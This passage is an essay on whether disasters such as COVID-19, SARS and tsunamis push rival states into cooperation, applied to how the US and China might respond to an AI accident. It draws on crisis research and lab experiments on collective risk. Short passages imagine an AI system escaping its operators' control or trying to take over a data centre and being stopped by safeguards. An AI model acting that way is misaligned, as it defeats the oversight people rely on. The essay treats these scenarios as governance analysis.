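Scholars disagreed early on about how much the pandemic would matter. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist who had worked on China policy at the State Department, argued in *A Modern Tragedy?* (2020) that the two countries had strong reasons to cooperate against the virus, and that blaming each other was damaging an already strained relationship. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, stated his view in the title of his essay, *The Pandemic Will Accelerate History Rather Than Reshape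 It* (2020). Daniel Drezner argued in *The Song Remains the Same* (2020) that the pandemic would have little lasting effect because it had not greatly changed the distribution of power or what states wanted.

Events since then mostly support Haass's view. Before the pandemic, Trump had often held back officials who wanted a harder line, partly to protect his trade deal. Between May and August 2020, his government tightened the rules on chips for Huawei, closed the Chinese consulate in Houston and moved to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Those officials had wanted such measures for years, and the pandemic removed much of Trump's reason to refuse them, though China's new security law in Hong Kong also hardened opinion.

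The technology controls that matter most for the AI race came later, in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It cited the chips' military uses and would probably have imposed the controls without COVID-19. The pandemic may have had a more direct effect on both governments' desire for self-sufficiency. Shortages made them fear depending on foreign suppliers, and in the following two years Xi promoted a strategy of greater self-reliance and Congress voted to subsidise American chip factories. Both governments had wanted more production at home before 2020, but they could now cite the shortages as a reason.

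### Why SARS went differently

China's government had also concealed an earlier outbreak. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, and officials hid its extent for months. In April 2003, under pressure from abroad and from a whistleblowing doctor, the government dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began to report honestly. The disease killed 774 people, none of them in the United States. According to The Option Space, international collaboration contained SARS within four months and led governments to revise the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, in 2005.

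SARS improved relations between American and Chinese health officials. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built up a joint programme with its Chinese counterpart, and American epidemiologists worked in Beijing. In the spring of 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory at a research institute in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. China acknowledged the accident, the head of its disease control centre resigned, and the two governments had no lasting quarrel over it.

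The 2003 SARS outbreak involved the same two governments, a similar virus and the same early secrecy, but the result was very different. At the time, the United States wanted China's help against terrorism and in talks with North Korea, and China was too poor and weak to look like a challenger. COVID-19 has also killed about 9,000 times as many people as SARS, and American politicians in 2003 did not have a million deaths to explain. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the rivalry and how much from the death toll.

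The rivalry had also weakened the arrangements made after SARS. The CDC's Beijing office shrank from about 47 people in early 2017 to about 14 by the time the new virus appeared. China was still legally required to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency, but nobody could make Wuhan's officials willing to look for one.

Rivalry does not always prevent cooperation on disease. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the WHO in 1949 and 1950 and returned a few years later. Soviet and American officials then worked together on the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Soviet Union supplied vaccine for it. Neither country blamed the other for smallpox, and both had plenty of vaccine.

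### The cooperation that did come

COVID-19 did produce international agreements, though without the United States. In June 2024 the WHO's members, including the United States under the Biden administration, amended the International Health Regulations by consensus. ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025) says the amendments created a category called "pandemic emergency" for the most dangerous outbreaks. On 18 July 2025 the Trump administration announced in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that it refused the amendments, so they do not bind the United States.

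The larger result was the Pandemic Agreement, which covers preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines, tests and treatments. In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate it. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reports a committee vote of 124 to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran and Italy. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). China supported it, but the United States had left the talks after Trump returned to office that January.

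The agreement is not yet in force. Governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, which is meant to ensure that countries quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs and get fair access to the resulting medicines. They missed their May 2026 deadline, and Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that the delay cast doubt on when the agreement could take effect.

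The dispute over sharing samples and data is mostly between richer and poorer countries. Wealthy governments bought up the vaccines, so poorer ones want legal guarantees before they share. In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan (2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke in September demanded binding contracts with drug makers. The African countries have proposed that each country or region keep its own samples and data and release them only to manufacturers that sign such contracts.

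Cullinan quotes their objection to a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). European governments want any transfer of technology to be voluntary. The September round ended without consensus, though delegates told Ramakrishnan that positions were getting closer (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November the negotiators again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

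The United States has stayed hostile to the project. On 25 September 2026 it objected to a United Nations declaration on pandemics, partly because the text mentioned the unfinished annex. The declaration was not binding on any government (World Socialist Web Site, *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration*, 2026). The General Assembly still adopted it within weeks.

Whether the United States still belongs to the WHO is disputed. Trump gave notice of withdrawal again on his first day back in office, and the US government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. WHO (2026) responded that the decision made "both the United States and the world less safe". When the country joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave provided it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed, but RNZ (2026) put its unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at around $260 million.

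Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* puts the American debt to the WHO at $280 million. It reports that the WHO has not accepted the American withdrawal, and that its members agreed in May 2026 to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt is still unpaid. The withdrawal forced the agency to cut its planned budget by 21 per cent and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) notes that China now pays the largest compulsory contribution but still gives little voluntarily. Even the body meant to organise cooperation has thus become a place where the two countries gain or lose influence.

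### Whether an AI accident would be read differently

The optimists' best reply is that the race between the United States and China did not cause COVID-19. Neither government was trying to build the virus before the other did, so the pandemic gave them no reason to doubt the value of winning. The link between racing and disaster would be much clearer if a company released an AI system too early because it feared a Chinese competitor, and the system blacked out half of America.

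In the blackout example, fear of the technology turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and blame meant that each side needed more trust in the other to hold back. COVID-19 brought the blame without that fear. Using the example's invented payoffs, a country would get 5 from racing and 4 from holding back if its rival held back, and 2 from racing and −3 from holding back if its rival raced. That is still a prisoner's dilemma, so there was no reason to expect the pandemic to slow a technology race. The pandemic should count more as evidence about how blame works than about how governments respond to a danger of their own making.

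Governments could also protect themselves from the virus with border controls and vaccines, whatever their rivals did. They would have less protection against another country's runaway AI, so a rival's restraint would be more valuable to them than China's help was in 2020.

But the pandemic may have come from research. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, scientists caused the disaster while studying the danger they hoped to prevent. That possibility alone could have led the two governments to discuss limits on risky experiments with viruses. Instead, each tightened its own rules. China passed a biosecurity law. The United States, which had funded some work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, cancelled the grant in April 2020, and in May 2025 Trump banned federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China and other "countries of concern". The Americans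 treated the danger largely as a Chinese one.

This part of the story most closely resembles an AI accident, and it is discouraging. An accident with a clear cause might turn out more like the SARS escape of 2004, though. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could help establish a cause quickly, if whoever had the accident was willing to use it.

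## Studies that compare many crises

People remember the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because agreements followed them. Crises that led to no agreement are mostly forgotten, so anyone who reasons from famous cases will probably overestimate how often a disaster brings cooperation. Suppose 10 out of 100 crises led to agreements. If historians wrote about all 10 and only 10 of the other 90, half the crises in their books would have led to an agreement.

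Researchers can reduce this bias by selecting crises by a fixed rule, regardless of what happened afterwards. They lose detail, though, because a dataset can record that two states had a dispute but rarely what their leaders learned from it.

### Disasters and diplomacy

Ilan Kelman has spent more than twenty years studying whether earthquakes, floods and epidemics bring enemies together. He reports on his website, Disaster Diplomacy, that disasters can speed up diplomacy for some weeks or months when it already has another basis, such as trade links or secret negotiations, but they do not create new diplomacy. Over several years, distrust and changes of leader matter more than the disaster. Disasters also sometimes make a conflict worse.

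The tsunami of 26 December 2004 is a useful test because it hit two countries with civil wars. Kelman's *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, published by E-International Relations, compares the aftermath in each. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the government and the rebels signed a peace deal in August 2005, and the peace has lasted. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarrelled over access and the distribution of aid. Sri Lankan voters elected a hard-line president in November 2005, and the army won the war in 2009.

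The two sides in Aceh had started negotiating 48 hours before the tsunami, so the peace there is a less clear success for disaster diplomacy than it appears. Kelman accepts that the disaster gave them room to make peace. Previous efforts had failed, so nobody can know whether these talks would have succeeded without the disaster.

Greece and Turkey followed a similar pattern in 1999, when deadly earthquakes struck the two countries three weeks apart. Their governments had already begun a cautious reconciliation. Public enthusiasm after the earthquakes helped it along, but the pressure for quick results nearly derailed it.

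Governments may also refuse help for political reasons. Cuba rejected American aid during a drought in 1998, and the United States turned down offers from Cuba, Venezuela and Iran after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. American and Cuban weather scientists worked together throughout Fidel Castro's rule, and Kelman thinks the most likely reason they could is that their governments didn't know about it.

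Kelman's conclusion is hard to disprove, since almost any two governments have some trade or cultural tie that could count as an existing basis for cooperation. He admits that many historical archives have not been searched, and that it is difficult to decide when a case begins. For example, starting the Aceh case on 26 December, the day of the tsunami, makes the disaster look like the cause of peace, while starting it on 24 December makes the disaster look like only a contributing factor.

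Still, Kelman's findings suggest that the timing of an AI disaster matters. A disaster now, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue, would have more diplomacy to speed up than one before that agreement. But earthquakes do not result from competition between the states they hit. Although his cases can show whether shared suffering makes enemies less hostile, they can't show whether fear of a technology makes them want to stop building it.

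### Shocks and long rivalries

Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries between states since 1816 and classify 63 of them as enduring. Hostility in an enduring rivalry tends to stay steady for decades, so researchers have looked for what changes it.

In *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, Goertz and Diehl (1995) proposed that enduring rivalries begin and end around large political shocks, such as world wars, changes of territory and shifts in the balance of power. They concluded that a shock is a modest necessary condition, meaning that rivalries seldom begin or end without one. This doesn't mean that a shock usually ends a rivalry.

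A world war also counts as a shock to every rivalry that exists at the time, so some rivalries will end near a world war by coincidence. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (Bennett, 1998) tested shocks alongside security concerns and domestic politics, and the results for shocks depended on how shocks were measured. *Shocks to the System* (Colaresi, 2001) found that rivalries between great powers end more often when power is becoming less concentrated.

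An AI accident that blacked out half a country for a week would be much smaller than a world war, and it would barely change the distribution of power. These studies therefore give little reason to expect it to end the rivalry between the United States and China. But the two countries could restrain one kind of technology while remaining rivals, as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

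*Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the question. It examined rivalries from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time until the next militarised dispute, a confrontation in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses force. The proposed explanation is that leaders who handled a disaster badly turn to a more aggressive foreign policy to distract the public. The effect was most common among rivals with serious internal strife and several rivalries at once.

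The United States and China both have several rivals, though neither has internal conflict on the scale of a civil war. Their quarrel over COVID-19 looks like a milder version of the same thing, conducted through accusations and sanctions. But Lee and colleagues measured disputes, so their results do not show whether disasters also led to quiet agreements or changed the pace of an arms race.

Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, they argue that research on the Indo-Pacific has focused on how disasters increase the risk of conflict and neglected the possibility that they reduce it, at least temporarily. An army that is busy rescuing people has fewer soldiers available to fight. But such a pause would come from exhaustion, and a blackout caused by AI might not exhaust the companies building the next system.

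### What repeat opponents learn

The political scientist Russell Leng tested whether rival states handle a crisis better after going through an earlier one together. His 1983 paper, *When Will They Ever Learn?*, covered six pairs of states, each of which had gone through three successive crises. States that did badly in one crisis tended to bargain more coercively in the next.

Leng had expected this because he thought policymakers see crises as tests of power and resolve. A government that gets its way will repeat what it did, while one that fails will decide it was too soft. Soviet officials apparently decided they had been too soft in the Cuban missile crisis.

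Leng's later study, *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* (2000), follows the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. In the quarter-century after the Second World War, these rivalries produced twelve major crises and seven wars. The lessons leaders drew most often led to tactics that raised hostility and made war more likely the next time. Leng also found that when the superpowers mediated in the Middle East and South Asia, the states they helped took greater risks in later crises. A channel for AI incidents could conceivably have a similar side effect if governments came to rely on it to contain whatever went wrong.

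Leng's 1983 study found that pairs of states learned badly from their crises, but it included only pairs that had a third crisis. It therefore left out any pair that learned to avoid crises after the first, which makes its findings too pessimistic about whether states learn.

An AI accident may also have no winner or loser. The states Leng studied were bargaining over something, and each could say afterwards whether it had won. If Washington and Beijing treated a blackout as a technical failure, neither would have lost to the other. But if one accused the other and demanded concessions, the blackout would become the kind of crisis Leng studied, and the side that backed down would probably be tougher next time.

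### Focusing events and policy windows

A government's response to a disaster also depends on who at home is ready to use the disaster politically. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies focusing events, the sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to reading notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland analysed testimony to the US Congress and coded each speaker's tone and affiliation.

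The results differed by type of disaster. Discussion of earthquakes focused on reducing future damage, while discussion of hurricanes focused mostly on relief. Birkland attributes this to the broader and more cohesive coalition that earthquake specialists formed. Oil spills differ from both because there is somebody to blame. Outrage over the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, ended what Birkland describes as a fourteen-year logjam, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year.

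The political scientist John Kingdon explained such moments as policy windows. In his account, a government makes a major change when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new leader has taken office. The window closes quickly, so much depends on "policy entrepreneurs", people who have been waiting with a proposal and push it through. The *Exxon Valdez* spill opened such a window.

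The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also created an opening for new policy, although it was a product launch and not a disaster. The chatbot reached 100 million users in about two months. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, and the United States and China both signed a non-binding declaration on AI risks at a British summit a year later.

Kingdon based his account on American domestic policy. An agreement between rivals is harder because policy windows have to open in both capitals at once. If an accident had an independent 50% chance of opening each window, both would open only a quarter of the time. An accident that hurt both countries on the same day would make the windows more likely to coincide. The two governments would also need to have similar solutions in mind. A disaster that opened a window for a safety treaty in one capital might open one for a crash programme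 in the other.

### Five conditions for an agreement

One comparison, written for people who work on AI governance, applies Kingdon's account to four historical cases. It concludes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions are met: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives and an available solution. The table compares these conditions with what happened in each case.

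| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution that could convene rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Only after the treaty | No |
| Harm across borders | Very little | Yes | Expected | Yes |
| Political incentives to cooperate | Weak | Strong for warnings | Strong enough after long bargaining | Weak between the United States and China |
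| Available solution | Mostly domestic reforms | Existing guidelines | Possible substitutes, not yet ready | Partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Binding cuts | An agreement without the United States, not yet in force |

The conditions are sensible, but the four cases can't show that all of them matter. A suitable institution existed in all four, so its presence can't explain why the results differed. The argument that institutions matter relies instead on a plausible guess about what would have happened in 1986 without the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a hotline without any such body, which suggests that an institution may be less necessary for agreements between two states than for agreements among a hundred.

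The ozone hole also fits the comparison less well than assumed. Edward Parson's chronology contradicts the comparison's claim that the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes ready.

Five conditions that can each be present or absent have 32 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them. The conditions were also rated after the outcomes were known, which is a particular problem for political incentives. In early April 1986, few people would have predicted that the Soviet government would soon describe a reactor accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The accident itself helped create the incentive that supposedly explains the response. It would be fairer to rate the conditions for each crisis before its outcome is known.

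The comparison presents its five conditions as a rough guide, not a predictive model, because they overlap. It also counts agreements, which states can reach without slowing a race. Chernobyl came closest to meeting all five conditions, but the two conventions that followed it set no limits on reactors.

### Which AI disasters could serve as warnings

In a 2026 analysis, some researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI set out eight tests for judging warning shots before they happen. The event must be likely, and it must come early enough for governments to respond. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and it must turn them against further development instead of making them want more. A suitable policy must also be ready.

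The researchers left out the last test because it depends little on the event. They gave five kinds of event a rough grade of pass, uncertain or fail on each of the other tests, but did not assign numerical probabilities. The table gives their main reasons.

| Event | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Sudden, deadly and impossible to ignore | AI's part may be impossible to prove, and governments would want AI for the response |
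| AI in military command | Leaders would see its power directly | It has spread gradually and partly in secret, and armies benefit from it |
| Armed robots used by soldiers or police | Footage would be shocking | People are getting used to them, and may blame the manufacturer or the police |
| Much better drone software written by AI | One drone might defeat ten older ones | Most governments would want it too |
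| Cyberattack on vital services | It would disrupt daily life, and AI's part may be fairly easy to detect | People half expect it, and would probably turn to AI for defence |

Two past cyberattacks show why visible disruption matters. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. A technically less impressive attack in 2021 became far better known. Criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and although they never touched the pipeline's controls, the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol.

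The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. They count a response as adequate only if it would avert human extinction, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing could be useful without meeting that standard. All five of their events involve people using AI as a weapon or a tool. They leave the case of an AI system escaping its operators' control for later work. Such an event might score better, because it would be more surprising than another cyberattack, and it would be harder to argue that "we need more AI to defend ourselves" if the AI itself had been the attacker.

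The researchers' tests leave out what rival governments would believe about each other. A backlash against AI in the United States alone might convince Beijing that it could now catch up. The researchers do consider one form of this problem, in which a hostile state uses AI to attack power or water supplies during a crisis. They expect people would be angry at that state and give little thought to the technology.

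### The five conditions in late 2026

The institutional condition is mostly unmet. The International Atomic Energy Agency was almost thirty years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and both blocs belonged to it. No comparable body for AI has technical staff whom both Washington and Beijing trust. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to assess evidence. The international network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 without China. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could partly make up for this in a crisis involving only the United States and China.

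Whether the cause of an accident would be clear depends on the AI system. A company that runs its AI on its own computers may have records of what the AI did. In 2025, for example, the American developer Anthropic detected a largely automated hacking campaign through its own monitoring. But anyone can run a downloadable model without leaving such records. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not immediately clear whether AI was involved.

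Whether an AI accident harmed more than one country would depend on the kind of accident. The American and Chinese power grids are not connected, so a blackout like the one Geoffrey Hinton predicts could easily hit only one of the two countries. A financial crash or a program that copied itself from computer to computer would be more likely to hurt both.

Both governments have agreed to talk about the risks, which is more than Kelman would require for a disaster to speed up cooperation. But neither has agreed to stop competing for the most powerful systems, and an accident would have to overcome that interest before it could lead to limits on development.

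*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. But governments would need ways to check compliance, and two rivals could not build those in the few weeks or months when they might be willing to agree. A stronger duty to report accidents would be much quicker to adopt, because a reporting channel already exists and neither side would have to slow down.

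## Experiments on how people respond to near-misses and shared danger

Historians can only estimate how much of what followed Chernobyl was due to the accident. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who hears about a disaster or suffers a small one, then comparing those people with everyone else. These experiments are less realistic, however, because most participants were students and those who suffered a disaster lost only a few euros.

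### Why a lucky escape often reassures people

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers fail to learn from near-misses, disasters that chance prevented, because they see them as successes and so feel safer. In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, which they later described in the Harvard Business Review, people controlled a simulated Mars rover. They learned that there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, and that such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of that half chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

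The people who drove on had some reason to, because surviving several storms is some evidence that a rover is tough. But Dillon, in *Close encounters*, a summary of this research, thinks near-misses mostly change how dangerous an event feels and have much less effect on people's estimates of its likelihood. A Newswise press release about a 2011 study of floods and hurricanes reports that professional risk experts, like students, took fewer precautions if they had experienced a near-miss.

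Some near-misses do alarm people. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin of George Mason University explained why in a 2012 paper. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), reports that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near-miss) underestimate the next danger and take more risk. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near-miss) are more likely to protect themselves.

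The same near-miss can reassure people or alarm them. Suppose a hurricane brings down a tree in somebody's garden. One neighbour notices that all the houses are still standing, while another notices that the tree missed a child's bedroom by a metre. In the experiments, information about harm pushed people toward alarm. People who heard about an earlier near-miss with no bad consequences prepared less for the next hurricane than people who heard nothing, but hearing about a near-miss with vivid damage did not have this effect. Without such details, people are usually reassured. The research is "unequivocal" on this point, according to an article published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists.

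Much of the evidence on near-misses comes from hypothetical scenarios, but Dillon describes a study of real evacuations with a different result. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

If an AI system tried to take over a data centre and failed, its developer could truthfully announce that the safeguards had worked. An investigator might add that they worked only because a technician had stayed late that night. The developer would have good reason to leave this out, as would its government if it wanted the programme to continue, while a rival government would have good reason to emphasise it. Each side could then treat its own near-misses as proof of competence and the other's as proof of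 recklessness, which is the belief that produces the saviour premium.

Dillon says researchers still need to find out what happens in a group when a near-miss reassures some members and frightens others. Kennedy's former advisers were still split in this way 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis. If officials use the new American-Chinese channel to report AI near-misses, the experiments suggest they should describe the fault and also the harm it nearly caused.

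### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In another kind of experiment, members of a group risk losing their money unless they pay enough between them to prevent it. Manfred Milinski, a German biologist, and his colleagues devised the best-known version in 2008 as a model of dangerous climate change. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing it all.

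A fair share was €20. The table shows what a student could expect to keep by paying that share or by paying nothing, if the other five each paid theirs. The last column gives the results.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Pays a fair share | Pays nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
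| 10 per cent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students responded to danger roughly as game theory predicts. When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, paying was a bad deal, and no group reached the target. At 90 per cent, a student who trusted the others could expect to keep five times as much by paying, yet half the groups still fell short. Paying was only worthwhile if the others paid too, because a student who put in €20 in a group that fell short could expect to keep €2, against €4 for one who had paid nothing. This is an assurance game with six players, and even strong fear of loss did not assure them that the others would pay.

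The loss came at the end, so nobody could react to it. Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2015), in *Adversity is a school of wisdom*, had 280 students in Hamburg play a game in which disasters happened during the game. Groups of four played repeated rounds. After each round, there was a 20 per cent chance that the game would end and the players would move to new groups. In each round, every player had 25 tokens and a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 of them. A player could pay 5 tokens to help protect the group.

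In one version, each payment cut the probability of the disaster by 10 percentage points. In another, it cut the damage by 4 tokens without changing the probability. The two are worth the same on average. Either way, a payment saves each of the four players 2 tokens, or 8 in total, but leaves the payer 3 tokens worse off. Yet players chose to pay 59 per cent of the time when paying made the disaster less likely, and only 38 per cent when it made the disaster less harmful. Governments might similarly prefer a treaty to prevent an AI disaster over better defences against one, though they can build defences without anyone else's help.

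In the version where payments reduced the probability of disaster, what players did after a disaster depended on what they had done before it.

| | Paid in the next round after a disaster | Paid in the next round after no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had paid | 79 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Players who had not paid | 22 per cent | 13 per cent |

After a disaster, some players who had not been paying for protection started to, while some who had paid and suffered anyway were discouraged and stopped. On these figures, a disaster raises cooperation when fewer than about 45 per cent of players are paying and lowers it when more are. This is only a rough calculation, since disasters were more common in groups where few people paid, and some of the discouraged players may have been reacting to their partners rather than to the disaster.

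If something similar is true of states, it matters whether an accident comes before or after an agreement. An accident could lead two racing governments to cooperate, but if they had already agreed to slow down, it might end their cooperation, because each could decide that its sacrifice had achieved nothing. People who hope for a warning shot usually imagine an accident that comes before any agreement.

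Köke and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know the cause. In one version, players learned after every round whether the disaster would have happened if none, one, two, three or all four of them had paid. They chose to pay 54 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 59 per cent among players without this information. One player's payment made the difference only a tenth of the time, so players usually learned that their own payment would have changed nothing. Correctly identifying the cause of an AI accident would remove false blame, but it might also show a government that its own restraint would not have prevented the accident.

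### Why it matters where the danger line is

Milinski's students knew that €120 would be enough to prevent the disaster. Real governments rarely know how much restraint is enough, and *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that not knowing this damaged cooperation far more than not knowing how large the disaster would be.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. A fair share was therefore 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

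| What the students did not know | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, almost all of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one person broke a promise. Groups that did not know it proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips. In the follow-up questionnaire, many students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

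Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate before cooperation fails. In theory, if your group is about to buy just enough chips to be completely safe, buying one fewer saves you €1 but loses you the €0.05 that the chip would have earned, leaving you €0.95 better off. It also slightly raises your chance of losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, one missing chip adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which costs you €1.50 on average, so you buy the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, it adds only 5 per cent, or €0.75, so you don't. Everyone else reasons in the same way, and the group buys too few chips to be safe.

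The type of game changes when the range is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. Narrower ranges produce an assurance game (Barrett and Dannenberg call it a coordination game), and wider ones produce a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg tested five ranges on 500 students.

| Threshold | Average cost of one missing chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
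|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18 per cent |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The pledges column is the most interesting for rival states. The researchers assigned the students to groups at random, so those in the bottom row were presumably no less honest than those in the top row. They broke their promises because the game rewarded cheating and gave them good reason to expect it from others. Some of the distrust between Washington and Beijing may likewise come from their situation. If so, clearer knowledge of the danger would reduce it even if neither government thought better of the other.

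An accident could therefore help most by showing where the danger lies. If a model above a certain level of ability escaped its developer's control, and both governments could see that weaker models with the same safeguards had not, they would know roughly what level to stay below. They would learn much less from a blackout caused by an unremarkable, badly configured system. It could even make matters worse, because people who had thought the danger was years away would suspect that it might be anywhere.

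In theory, fear of a larger loss could also help. Doubling the loss to €30 would move the switch to a range about 32 chips wide, so the 140 to 160 and 135 to 165 games should become assurance games. The size of a disaster matters here because everyone might hold back, but it has no effect in Tan's model, where someone always deploys. In a group facing the 100 to 200 range, though, each member would need to fear losing at least €95, more than six times the loss Barrett and Dannenberg used.

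These games probably exaggerate how much a clear line would restrain an AI race. A student who bought too few chips saved a little money and gained no power over the other nine, whereas a state that went closer to the line than its rival might gain a decisive advantage. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a line that inspectors could measure, such as a limit on computing power, would have to keep moving.

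### A warning halfway through

Accidents happen after a race has begun, when both sides have already formed habits. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning can still change behaviour at that stage. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90 per cent of whatever they had left if the group missed its target.

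Ten groups knew that the target was $120, and their average chance of escaping the loss was 90 per cent. Ten others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and their chance was 42 per cent. The remaining twenty began with the same wide range, but after five rounds an unexpected message narrowed it. When the new range was $84 to $156, the warning did not help, and the chance was 38 per cent. When it was $108 to $132, contributions jumped at once and the chance rose to 61 per cent.

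The jump in contributions was statistically significant, but the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent was not, because there were only ten groups of each kind. The groups that got the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe by contributing $132 between them, only $2 more per person than the $120 in the middle of the range, but only two of the ten did. The rest mostly aimed for the middle, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Governments that learned roughly where AI becomes uncontrollable might similarly agree to stop about halfway into the uncertain range.

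Earlier games that Hurlstone and colleagues review suggest that announcing intentions and setting an intermediate target might help a warning succeed. In one game, a computer forced three members of each group to pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players then took over, they kept to this unfair pattern. But groups that could announce what they meant to pay were much more likely to escape it, because the richer players signalled that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. In another game, an intermediate target halfway through modestly improved the groups' chances of reaching the final one. For rival states, a working dialogue and a first, limited agreement could serve these purposes if they existed before the accident.

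### Who gets the blame

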